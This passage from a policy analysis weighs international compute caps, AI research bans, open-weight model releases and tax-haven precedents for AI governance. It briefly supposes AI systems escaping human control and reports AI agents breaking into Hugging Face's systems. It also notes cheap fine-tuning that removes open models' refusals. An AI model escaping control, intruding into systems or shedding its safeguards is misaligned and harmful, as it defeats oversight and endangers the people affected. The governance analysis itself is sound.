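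- The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance, so a company that keeps spending the same amount still improves.

Together these imply that the largest investors reach a new capability first, smaller companies later, and individuals perhaps last. By the time individuals reach it, the largest investors have reached a better one.

Pilz and colleagues see the interval as a chance to prepare. Leading developers can test their models for dangerous abilities and warn governments. They can use the models for defence, for instance to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Governments can restrict other things an attacker would need, such as laboratory equipment or made-to-order DNA.

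Some specialised models are exceptions because they need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a hundredth of MIRI's monitoring threshold. A specialised model of that size could help someone design a weapon before any large developer has encountered the danger.

A cap on the leaders changes the order in which leaders and outsiders reach a dangerous capability. Suppose the capability would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, ten times as much as Grok 4. The leader can train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and increases its compute fivefold a year, roughly the recent trend. An outsider has about 14,500 H100s, a tenth of what the leader uses, and never gets more. Both have access to the same training methods, which become 3× more efficient each year.

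Without a cap, the leader's compute and methods together improve 15-fold a year, so it reaches the capability in about ten months. The outsider needs a 100-fold improvement from methods alone, which takes 4.2 years. Everyone else therefore has over three years to prepare before the outsider catches up. If a cap stops the leader short of the capability and methods keep improving, the outsider still reaches it after 4.2 years, but it gets there first, before anyone has studied the capability or has a stronger model to defend with.

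Whether this makes the cap a mistake depends on the danger. If people could misuse the capability but others could defend against it, the members have given up three years of preparation. If the danger is a system that nobody can control, advance warning is of little use, because the first system to reveal the danger is also the first that could escape. Without the cap, the leader would have caused that disaster after ten months, and the cap has delayed it by more than three years.

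Pilz and colleagues similarly expect a joint pause by developers to work only while few actors have the capability. A long pause would need global coordination and strict oversight of compute, because the access effect would keep giving more actors the capability. Even those measures might not be enough.

### How far behind are the followers?

Only Scher and colleagues estimate separate lags for China, at about six months, and the next state, at a couple of years. Their estimates are more than a year old, and the November 2026 rule on rented compute may lengthen China's lag. Lags between leading companies were shorter. In the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, the ten best models were within 0.2 points of one another on a scale where the frontier advanced 0.55 points a year, a difference of about four months.

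If better methods cut the compute needed to match a run by a factor of g each year, a follower with 1/R of the original compute can catch up through those methods alone in ln R / ln g years. After two years, it would need 1/9 of the original compute if g is 3, 1/36 if g is 6 and 1/256 if g is 16. For Grok 4's run, those fractions are about 16,000, 4,000 and 570 H100s.

So "a couple of years" could apply to a state with a respectable national supercomputer, or to one with a few small data centres. Many states fit either description. They would still need people who could do the work, most of whom are at the leading companies.

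### Do better methods depend on big experiments?

An outsider with little compute might gain less from better methods than the table implies. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues rebuilt small language models with individual improvements removed and measured how much more compute the models needed (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). Most improvements saved less than half the compute, and together they reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

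The exception was the change from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from about 8× at a modest level of performance to 29× at a higher one. By extrapolation to the scale of large models in 2023, this change and a better split of compute between model size and amount of data explained 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with more compute.

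The 3× and 6× estimates come from years when developers kept building larger clusters. If an agreement capped that growth, the part of the gain that depends on scale would stop. Epoch AI's Anson Ho derives a rate of about 2.2× a year at 10^23 FLOP from these results. At that rate, a 500-fold fall would take almost eight years.

But the result is less reassuring about a well-equipped holdout. The experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, with results extrapolated to 10^23. A holdout with 290 H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in 100 days. That is beyond even the extrapolated range, and the holdout would get the transformer's full advantage at that scale.

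Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Compute explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, but methods mattered far more well below it. The compute needed to reach a low score on a general knowledge test fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. An outsider therefore can't overtake the leaders through better methods alone, but it can reach a level they passed some time ago. This is reassuring about the risk of a race, but not about dangers that begin at a fixed level of capability.

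Much of that progress was private. Some developers were up to 61 times more efficient than others, at least with smaller models. The progress that all developers shared raised efficiency 7.5× between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3× a year. An outsider with only public knowledge would therefore belong in the top row of the table, even if the leading companies were improving much faster.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It estimates the compute used to develop each innovation, which is separate from what it takes to benefit from one. Half of them could have been developed under a limit of eight H100s. Barnett, another co-author of MIRI's draft, concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

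His count treats trivial and major improvements equally, and among the innovations that used significant compute, the amount needed doubled each year. Researchers at the leading companies also say that many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so somebody has to test them at scale. Still, the transformer, which accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured, came from researchers who used no more compute than their predecessors. An outsider with a few thousand chips could look for such ideas and test them at a scale that matters.

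### Would a halt on research slow outsiders?

Scher and colleagues at MIRI want to stop AI research as well as training. They worry about sudden drops in the compute needed to reach a given capability, as well as its steady fall of 3× a year. By one estimate, the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of progress at once. Another such jump might give an agreement's members no time to respond.

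Under the MIRI Technical Governance Team's plan, inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because a new method would be evidence of forbidden research. Members would also pay for former AI developers to move to safer work, and researchers who moved abroad to continue their work would risk arrest.

A halt could slow outsiders greatly, because most frontier research happens in the states it would bind. Suppose, for illustration, that members do 80% of the research and that progress on a logarithmic scale is proportional to research. If members stop, progress slows from 3× a year to 3^0.2, or about 1.25×. The 500-fold fall then takes 28 years instead of 5.7. Starting from 16×, it takes 11 years instead of 2.2. Both results fit the team's guess that a state with little compute would need many years.

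The calculation leaves out methods that companies have already found but kept secret. Pilz and colleagues observed that such methods spread mainly when employees change companies. The most efficient developers are 61 times as efficient as the least efficient. If researchers leaving the halted projects gave an outsider a one-off gain of that size, the 28 years would shrink to about ten and the 11 years to about four. That is an extreme case, but a research ban that drove many researchers to leave could lose much of its benefit in the first year.

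A research ban would also be much harder to enforce than a limit on training. Half of the innovations Barnett studied could have been developed with eight H100s, which is half the number MIRI's draft would let anyone keep unmonitored. Inspectors who monitor chips would miss such work, so enforcing the ban would depend on monitoring people.

A ban on new algorithms might also miss the main source of progress. Ho thinks most of the gain may come from better training data, which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on. An outsider could buy or steal a good dataset without doing its own research.

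### What if AI systems do the research?

AI systems that can do AI research could undo the slowdown. Outsiders would then be limited by the chips they have to run these systems, rather than by a shortage of experienced researchers. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) suggests that automated search would be especially good at finding improvements that work at any scale, because the experiments need little compute and many can run at once.

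Some researchers expect progress in AI methods to accelerate explosively, as better AI systems find better methods, which make better AI systems. In the usual model, each doubling of the total research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Improvements come faster and faster if r is above 1 and fade out if it is below 1, and estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

Epoch AI's Ho notes that these estimates assume progress of 3× a year. Using his own figure of 10× would raise them and make an explosion more likely. But the estimates also credit research with gains that came from larger training runs, and correcting for that would make an explosion less likely. Ho leans towards expecting no explosion, but gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold improvement within a year of AI research being automated. At that pace, a 500-fold fall would take six or seven months.

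An outsider would be badly placed to start such a process, because the members would have far more chips to run automated researchers. But that advantage would go unused if the members had banned the research and the outsider had not. Scher and colleagues therefore want training to stop before anyone builds a system that can do a large share of AI research. They write that once such a system exists, an agreement would have to control running models as well as training them.

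## Do openly released models move the problem from training to use?

In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K2.5. It scores 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and Grok 4 scores 147, a difference well within the margin of error. A state that wants a model about as capable as Grok 4 can therefore download one instead of training its own on 145,000 chips for 100 days.

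A limit on training doesn't touch such a state, which needs only chips to run the model on. Nobody can undo a release, either. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model, and it loses all these options once strangers hold copies, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, the AI Security Institute, tests models for the British government.)

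### From thousands of chips to eight

The French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4 in late October, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. The model consists of about a trillion weights. If a computer stores N weights with b bits each, the file takes up

M = N × b / 8

bytes, because a byte is eight bits. At 16 bits per weight, a trillion weights take up 2,000 GB. Rounding each weight to four bits makes the model slightly less accurate but shrinks the file to 500 GB. Red Hat's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025) describes the same 75% saving for an earlier trillion-weight model. An H100 has 80 GB of memory and a standard server holds eight of them, so one server has 640 GB, enough for the whole model.

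Real files are a bit larger than the formula implies. Another trillion-weight model from Moonshot takes up about 555 GB, according to *Kimi K2.6 REAM-25%*, and the four-bit version of Mistral Large 4 about 610 GB, according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*. With the Mistral model loaded, eight H100s have only 30 GB left for the text it is working on. Mistral recommends four of Nvidia's newer B200s or B300s, which have more memory.

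Training the model took roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, according to Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026). The table assumes that each chip does 2.5 times the work of an H100, as a B300 does, and uses the same prices and power figures as earlier sections.

| | Training Mistral Large 4 | Running one copy |
|---|---|---|
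| H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 8 |
| Price of the chips | $310 million | $250,000 |
| Power for the chips | 9 MW | 12 kW |

At 40% of full speed, the training run would have used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take the single server about 200 years.

The 3.6 million H100-equivalents outside the United States and China would make 450,000 groups of eight. Most are in use for other work, and some have too little memory, but no agreement could keep a published model off all of them. MIRI's draft would not prevent such use, since it allows up to 16 unmonitored H100-equivalents, twice what this model needs.

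The largest open models need more memory. Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. At four bits each, the weights take up 1,400 GB, which would require 18 H100s, just over MIRI's limit. But six B300s, with 288 GB each, could also hold them and would count as only about 15 H100-equivalents, which is under the limit. A limit meant to cover running models as well as training them would have to count memory too.

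Removing a model's safeguards is also cheap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment that did so with ten harmful examples and less than $0.20 of further training. Mistral reports that its model refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, more than any other open model the company tested. These refusals protect against casual misuse, but anyone with the weights can try to train them away.

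### How far behind are open models?

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months. The table combines AISI's result with those listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and an estimate from *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models.

| What the test measures | Published | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | October 2025 | 3 | Epoch AI |
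| General capability | May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Length of task a model can complete | September 2026 | 4.4 | Mozilla |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and some longer attacks on simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On one of the longer attacks, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so success on them doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-protected company.

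AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap narrowed on its tests. Epoch's later figure for hacking comes from different tests, so comparing it with AISI's doesn't show whether the gap has widened again.

Other evidence suggests that these estimates of the lag are too short. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. This is less of a problem for AISI, which wrote its own tasks. But AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match two closed models from April 2026, which were unusually large advances in hacking ability. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. Kimi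 K3 also helped with attacks without refusing.

All these measurements predate November, when Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new closed models within ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Moonshot has since published a stronger model too, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Even if open models are really a year behind the best closed ones, governments take much longer than that to negotiate. The UN Secretary-General wants a framework within a year. If the recent pattern holds, anyone will by then be able to download models as capable as today's best closed ones, whatever the framework contains.

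### Would it be enough to bind the releasers?

The strongest open models come mainly from China, where Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, and from Mistral in France. American companies also publish models, but weaker ones. Mistral reports that on a test of work in a computer terminal, its own model scored 41%, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 40% and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 6%. An agreement among China, France and the United States would cover every developer known to publish models near the frontier.

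Such an agreement would be easier to monitor than limits on training, because a company can train a model in secret but can't publish one without the other members knowing at once. A delay before release is also feasible. Mistral held back its weights for about three weeks while developers, security experts and government authorities tested the model.

Existing rules do little about release. The American government reviews some closed models for hacking risk under a voluntary framework that leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Mozilla says Washington debated a ban on open models this summer and decided against it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24, so the presumption doesn't apply to it, even though it is about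 as capable as Grok 4. A rule on release would work better if it depended on the model's capabilities, which testers can measure because the model already exists.

If an agreement binds only the countries that release open models, one missing country can undermine it for everyone. A pact between the United States and China would leave out France, whose Mistral Large 4 is within a percentage point of China's GLM-5.3 on an independent index of coding ability. Scher and colleagues guessed that the next country was a couple of years behind. That now looks like an overestimate for coding, although Lautier notes that Mistral Large 4 ranks only fifth among open models on a broader index.

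More countries could start releasing models openly. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer could, by the estimate above, do a training run as large as Mistral's in under a month, and better methods keep reducing the compute required. Binding three states might therefore be enough in 2026 but not in 2029. A limit on training would need to cover the newcomers anyway, and if it did, they would have no dangerous model to release.

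A rule on release does not stop people from stealing model weights. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) warned in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that people might copy closed models against their developers' wishes. A 610 GB file takes less than an hour and a half to send over a one-gigabit connection. A thief gets the newest model with no lag, and the victim may never find out. But a state that steals a model to gain an advantage over its rivals has good reason not to share it, so theft probably spreads a model less widely than publication does. The best protection is security at the few companies whose models are worth stealing, and most of those companies are in states that even a small agreement would include.

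### Does every country with a server matter?

Because models are much easier to run than to train, Trager and colleagues expected actors in many states to acquire capabilities that could harm society. They proposed an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions, including those without AI developers. On this view, once a dangerous model is public, any country that hosts computing power could be a haven for using it.

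A country that joined the agreement could do more about harmful uses of a released model if they needed many copies of it. Running ten thousand copies of Mistral Large 4 would take about 80,000 H100s. A government could require data centres to identify customers using that many chips and ask what they were doing. Each additional country with such a rule would leave fewer places to run a huge automated fraud or an unlicensed research programme.

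Other projects need only one copy of a model. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that Firefox's developers had made public but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Eight chips in an office would be enough for such work, and the office could be in a member state. Inspectors would have no reason to visit it even if all 193 UN members adopted MIRI's draft.

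Universal membership therefore adds much less protection against small-scale misuse than it seems to. Defence matters more, and defenders have a few months to prepare with the best closed models before open ones catch up. Preparation may not help against a system that escapes control, so an agreement meant to prevent that has to stop developers from training the model, or at least from letting it leave their premises.

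### The case against restriction

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks that restricting open models could make the world less safe. Most countries can't train a frontier model, so downloading one is among their few ways to have an AI system that no foreign company controls. If rich countries take that away and offer nothing in return, he expects three results:

- People will use AI through informal channels that nobody oversees.
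- Countries will depend more on foreign cloud companies.
- Demand will move to suppliers outside Western rules.

He adds that closed models have the same technical weakness. The experiment with ten harmful examples also worked on a closed OpenAI model, which customers could train further over the internet. But OpenAI can screen that training or cut off the customer, which nobody can do when someone trains a copy of an open model on a private server.

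Most of Gomes's evidence for displacement comes from restrictions on chips and workplace tools, not on publishing weights. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Users can also switch only if another supplier exists. If the United States alone restricted open models, users would switch to Chinese or French ones, as Gomes predicts, but if China and France restricted theirs too, users would mostly be left with the models already published. His argument is therefore strong against a restriction by one country, and it gives that country a reason to get the others that release open models to join.

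Excluded states would still lose something. A hospital or ministry that wanted to run a strong model on its own machines would instead have to rent one from a company that could raise the price or end the service. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts most of the world's open models, used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Its chief executive argues that tools which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI replies that attackers adapt faster than a hospital can. Many other benefits don't require a model near the frontier. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone, and a rule limited to the most capable models wouldn't affect that use.

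Gomes would rather control the chips. He wants new ones to have tamper-resistant parts that record large training runs, report regularly to an authority, and tie each copy of a highly capable model to approved hardware. That last requirement gives up much of what he is defending, since people could no longer copy the strongest models freely. His plan also wouldn't cover chips that people already own. Gomes accepts this, and compares it to the phase-out of gases that damage the ozone layer, where old equipment stayed in use for years. But the damage from those gases adds up, so replacing most of the equipment solved most of the problem, whereas eight old chips might be enough to run a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

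He is more convincing about what to offer the states that lose access. He thinks subsidised use of strong models in monitored data centres would keep more users under observation, though not those determined to hide. It would also give a government that could host a future developer like Mistral a reason to accept a rule on model release.

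## What do tax havens, flags of convenience and offshore finance show?

Small countries have long earned money by hosting foreigners' profits, bank accounts and ships under easier rules than the owners face at home. Other governments have spent decades trying to limit the damage. Their results range from a two-thirds fall in hidden wealth to almost no change in the share of profits that companies shift to tax havens.

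### Profits that move on paper

A multinational company can report profits in a low-tax country without doing much business there. Its subsidiary in that country might own the company's patents and charge subsidiaries elsewhere for using them. These charges shift reported profits out of countries with higher taxes.

Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022), in *The Missing Profits of Nations*, measured profit shifting by comparing companies' profits with the wages they pay. Local companies in tax havens make 30 to 40 cents of profit for every dollar of wages, while foreign-owned companies in Ireland report eight dollars. Real differences between the two kinds of company explain only a small fraction of the gap, and most of the rest is profit shifted from other countries. They estimate that in 2015 multinationals shifted 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens.

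A country may want to become a haven because a lower tax rate can bring in more revenue. Suppose its own companies earn $1 billion a year and pay 25% tax, or $250 million. Cutting the rate to 5% would reduce that to $50 million. But if the low rate attracted $10 billion of foreign profits, the country would collect another $500 million, and its revenue would more than double. Tørsløv and colleagues found that havens collect more corporate tax, relative to national income, than countries with higher rates.

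If the $10 billion would otherwise have been taxed at 25%, other countries lose $2.5 billion, five times what the haven gains. They could afford to pay the haven to stop, although paying would give more countries a reason to become havens.

*Missing Profits of Nations Mistakes Tax Competition for Tax Evasion*, published by the Tax Foundation, an American think tank, argues that an early version of the estimate confuses ordinary competition among developed countries with evasion through rogue ones. That distinction matters for assigning blame, but it matters less for an AI agreement, because a host country that breaks no law can still defeat the purpose of everyone else's rules.

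In 2015 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, began a programme against profit shifting. *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* (Alstadsæter, Godar and colleagues, 2023) reports that multinationals were still shifting about 35% of their foreign profits, or $1 trillion, in 2022. It adds that the figure might have been higher without the programme.

### Hidden savings

Governments have done much better against individuals who hide money in foreign banks. Since 2017 they have exchanged bank data automatically. A bank reports its foreign customers' accounts to its own government, which passes the information to the customers' governments. More than 100 countries took part in 2023.

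Before 2013, households kept the equivalent of 10% of world GDP in tax havens, most of it undeclared. They still keep about as much there, but Alstadsæter and colleagues estimate that only about a quarter of it is now used to evade tax, and that offshore evasion has fallen by a factor of about three. The estimate depends on assumptions about who declares what, but a Danish study found a similar drop. Denmark's tax losses from offshore evasion by individuals fell 70% after the exchange of bank information began (Pinner, 2024, *Denmark's Tax Losses From Evasion Fell 70%, Study Says*).

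This success needed very wide membership, including the havens. Banks in the havens supply the information, so a haven that stays out can keep its customers' secrets. Even within the system, some banks report badly because they fear losing customers and have little to fear from foreign tax offices. Some customers have also moved their money into property, which the exchange doesn't cover. A rule that made large data centres report their customers could have a similar gap if those customers could use several small data centres instead.

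### A tax that somebody else can collect

A minimum tax tries to make low rates pointless. Under a 2021 deal that more than 140 countries and territories endorsed, large multinationals should pay at least 15% wherever they operate. Suppose a company earns $100 million in a haven that taxes it at 5%, so that $10 million is missing. Bruegel's *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026) explains who can collect it:

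- The haven can, through a local top-up tax.
- If it doesn't, the company's home country can.
- If the home country doesn't either, other countries where the company operates can.

A haven that stays out can't protect the company, because the $10 million then goes to a foreign treasury instead of the haven's own. By January 2026, 46 jurisdictions had a local top-up tax, including most of those with low corporate taxes or none. Of the precedents here, this arrangement comes closest to making a haven's consent unnecessary.

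The United States caused the deal more trouble than the havens did. President Trump rejected it in January 2025, and Congress drafted heavy taxes on income flowing from the United States to countries that used the last of the three powers against American companies. France and Germany gave way that June. Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side by Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) describes how the 147 jurisdictions in the negotiations agreed in January 2026 to exempt American groups from top-ups by home countries and by third countries, leaving them subject only to the local top-up.

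American companies also face a 14% minimum tax at home, but it is based on their average rate across all foreign countries. An American company that makes $100 million in profits taxed at 28% in one country and $100 million untaxed in another pays an average of 14%, so it owes nothing more at home. A European company in the same position would owe $15 million on the untaxed profits. The American company would owe this too if the second country had a local top-up tax. A draft European Parliament committee report says the new arrangement puts European companies at a disadvantage, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Minimum Tax Rules Hobble Europeans, EU Parliament Report Warns* (2026).

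Even so, the tax seems to have some effect. The OECD (2026) expects it to reduce profit shifting by 23% to 45%, compared with having no such tax, and to raise global corporate tax revenue by 3.2% to 5.4% a year. These figures come mostly from models, and the OECD helped to design the tax. The Cato Institute's *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* notes that the OECD once expected a revenue gain of 6.5% to 8.1%, and now puts the gain for 2024 at only 2.4% to 3.4%.

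Small havens mostly adopted the tax because they had nothing to gain by refusing, while a large economy threatened to retaliate and won an exemption. This is worrying for AI because a large state that members can't punish without badly hurting themselves may threaten an agreement on frontier training more than a small haven like Bermuda would.

### Ships under foreign flags

On the high seas, a ship is mainly under the law of the country where it is registered. Countries with open registries accept foreign-owned ships for a fee. According to Nussbaum's *Offshore* (2023), owners who register there can avoid things such as expensive safety requirements, taxes and rules on working conditions.

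At the start of 2026, ships registered in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands made up about 45% of the world fleet's carrying capacity, based on totals in *Maritime and other transport* (2026) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The biggest owners are in Greece, China and Japan. Greek owners control the most capacity, yet only 789 ships fly the Greek flag, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*.

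Other countries inspect ships that enter their ports, whatever flag they fly, and haven't tried very hard to abolish open registries. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, an agreement among maritime authorities in Europe and Canada, inspectors must give "no more favourable treatment" to a ship whose flag state never joined the treaty in question (Dutch government version, Officiële Bekendmakingen, 1996). Risk4Sea's *Ships of Non-Parties* lists similar clauses in several shipping treaties, including those on pollution and crew training. A non-party's ship won't have the treaty's certificates, so inspectors must check that it is about as safe and clean as a ship that has them.

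An owner who wants to trade with Rotterdam therefore gains little from a flag state that has stayed out of the pollution treaty. It is harder to say how much safer this has made shipping. Inspectors under the Paris agreement detained ships in 4.18% of cases in 2025, up from 3.81% in 2023, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026). The rise could mean that ships are getting worse or that inspectors are choosing better targets, and it can't show what condition ships would be in without inspections.

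Some owners have also found ways around the system, and inspectors at strict ports can do little about ships that never call there. The committee that reported the detentions was worried about ships with fraudulent registrations and certificates. World Ports' *The Top Registries and Ship Owning Nations of the World* reports that, as sanctions have multiplied, more ships have changed flags repeatedly or joined the "shadow fleet", which carries sanctioned cargo.

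Port inspection works because most ships keep coming back to ports that enforce the rules. Similarly, a company that sells an AI model wants customers in large markets, and governments there could refuse any model whose developer had broken the limits. But a government that trained a model for its own use, or a group that wanted one for an attack, would not need access to those markets.

### Lists of countries that launder money

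The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short. It can't fine these countries, but by listing them it warns banks elsewhere that doing business there is risky. Those banks may then add checks or refuse the business. This can hurt a listed country's whole economy, which gives its government a reason to act against the few banks or shell companies responsible.

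To get off a list, a country has to change its rules and persuade the FATF that it enforces them. The UAE, one of the most likely hosts for frontier training, was on the FATF's "grey list" from 2022 until early 2024, and came off after strengthening its controls. We can't tell from one case how often listing leads countries to change their laws, and new laws don't necessarily stop illicit money. Nussbaum thinks efforts against money laundering haven't been very successful, because rich clients can pay for good lawyers and money crosses borders faster than investigators can.

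Listing might work better on countries that host large training clusters, because it is easier for an inspector to check whether a 300 MW data centre is still running than whether thousands of bank clerks are asking customers the right questions. But listing would do little to a government that its trading partners had already cut off.

### A data haven in the North Sea

In 2000, some American entrepreneurs tried to build a haven for computing. Their company, HavenCo, put servers on a wartime anti-aircraft platform seven miles off the English coast, where Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had proclaimed the Principality of Sealand. They planned to store data that other countries' courts wanted to reach. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) reconstructs what happened.

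The founders hoped for revenue of $65 million by the end of the third year. They got about ten customers, mostly gambling sites. The company that provided the cable connection went bankrupt, which caused a two-month outage. The satellite link was about as fast as a good home connection of the time. Hosting a server on the platform cost roughly ten times as much as on land.

Most potential customers had little use for HavenCo. A court can order a company that does business in its territory to hand over data stored anywhere. Gambling sites had to incorporate in a country to take payments there, and once they had, they usually rented servers there too. Others found ordinary law lenient enough. The Tibetan government in exile, a HavenCo customer, ended up hosting its website in Arkansas. Serious criminals could use stolen credit cards to rent servers for free.

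The Bates family, which ran Sealand, later refused a Malaysian entrepreneur's proposal to stream films from there because they feared that the United States would get Britain to put pressure on them. One of HavenCo's founders says that the family took over the company in late 2002, although the family disputes his account. In its business plan, HavenCo had called such a breach unlikely because the company would control the platform.

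Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed because it had too little law rather than too much, since nobody could protect it from Sealand. Companies that train models in a foreign country face the same danger on a larger scale, because the host government can seize chips worth billions of dollars. But a real state such as Malaysia doesn't share Sealand's other weaknesses. It has power stations, fast internet connections, an army and international recognition.

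### Data centres at sea and in orbit

One of HavenCo's founders imagined servers "on ships, on the moon, and on orbiting satellites". A ship on the high seas is under its flag state's jurisdiction, and under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction over it. An owner could therefore put a data centre under the law of a country that had no other connection with it.

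A floating data centre is at least physically plausible. The chips for a training run like Grok 4's would need about 220 MW, and floating power stations of that size exist. But they need deliveries of large amounts of fuel, and failed chips need replacing. The data centre would therefore depend on suppliers and ports, and port inspectors could treat it like any other ship of a non-party.

Supplying 220 MW in orbit would take about two thousand times the output of the International Space Station's solar panels. It would also take many rocket launches, which few countries can provide, and technicians couldn't easily reach a broken chip. So orbit looks like a poor place to hide a frontier training run in the near future, though a much smaller run would need far less power and fewer launches.

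An agreement that covers both would be easy to write. Members could promise to apply the limits to anything they register or launch, and to their own companies under any flag. A non-party's company on a non-party's ship would still be exempt, but it could usually train more cheaply on the non-party's land.

### How compute compares

Tax havens and open registries attract business because what they host is easy to move. An accountant can move a profit by changing an entry, and a ship can change flags without changing its route. Computing varies more in how easily it moves, because a frontier training run has to happen where there are enough chips, while a downloaded model can be taken almost anywhere.

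| Activity | What has to move | How easily outsiders see it | What the host gains | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting profits | Contracts and accounts | Poorly without company reports | Tax on other countries' profits | Markets where the company sells |
| Hiding savings | Money in a bank account | Poorly unless banks report it | Business for its banks | Links to foreign banks |
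| Registering a ship | Paperwork | Ships easily, owners less so | Fees | Ports that admit the ship |
| A run like Grok 4's | Work for 145,000 H100s | Site often visible from space | Investment, rent, perhaps the model | Chips, power and skilled people |
| Running a downloaded model | A file | Hardly at all | Very little | About eight chips |

Nussbaum argues that if owners of huge, easily tracked ships can escape regulation, owners of AI systems will find it even easier. This seems right about finished models but wrong about frontier training. Shipowners can escape by changing a ship's flag, which takes only paperwork, but a frontier training run needs 145,000 chips. A 10^24 FLOP run falls somewhere in between, since the 290 H100s it needs would fit in a small corner of an ordinary data centre.

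Whether a country would host forbidden training also depends on what it would earn. The electricity for a run like Grok 4's would bring in about $70 million, and the host would keep only part of that. Investment in the site is worth much more, but most of it would come anyway if the site did permitted work. A host that wanted only money would have little reason to allow forbidden training if that could cut off its chip supply. A government that wanted the model for itself might accept that loss.

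### Would AI companies move?

Nussbaum expects AI companies to split their operations across countries, as companies do in offshore finance. In his example, a Bermuda holding company runs an Irish algorithm in a Brazilian data centre and sends the profits to Guernsey. He gives no case of a company that has done this to avoid AI rules. His nearest example counts against this expectation, because OpenAI responded to Italian regulators by temporarily withdrawing ChatGPT from Italy.

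The usual reply is that AI companies need the customers, staff and power where they already operate. Yahoo was in a similar position when a French court ordered it to remove auctions of Nazi memorabilia. As Grimmelmann recounts, it had French offices and sold advertising to French users, so ignoring the court would have been expensive. Large AI developers have even more to lose. Nussbaum accepts that big companies of this kind owned most of the best systems in 2023, but he expects smaller and less careful ones to catch up.

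But a company can stay where it is and still move the activity that the rules restrict. The eight dollars of profit per dollar of wages in Ireland are a sign that companies moved their profits there and left most of their staff elsewhere. An AI company can do something similar by renting a foreign cluster over the internet. Chinese companies already use roughly a million H100-equivalents this way, and data centres went to Johor when Singapore restricted them. So the need for customers and staff is a good reason to expect that headquarters will stay, but not that training runs will.

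If a company's headquarters stay in the country, the home government can still punish it for what it does abroad. The minimum tax works this way, and the OECD found no statistically significant fall in investment or employment at the companies covered in the tax's first year. But a year is a short time, and a company has less reason to move if it would owe the tax anyway. The tax also cost companies a modest amount, while a ban on training the next model might cost a developer most of its expected business, giving it a much stronger reason to leave.

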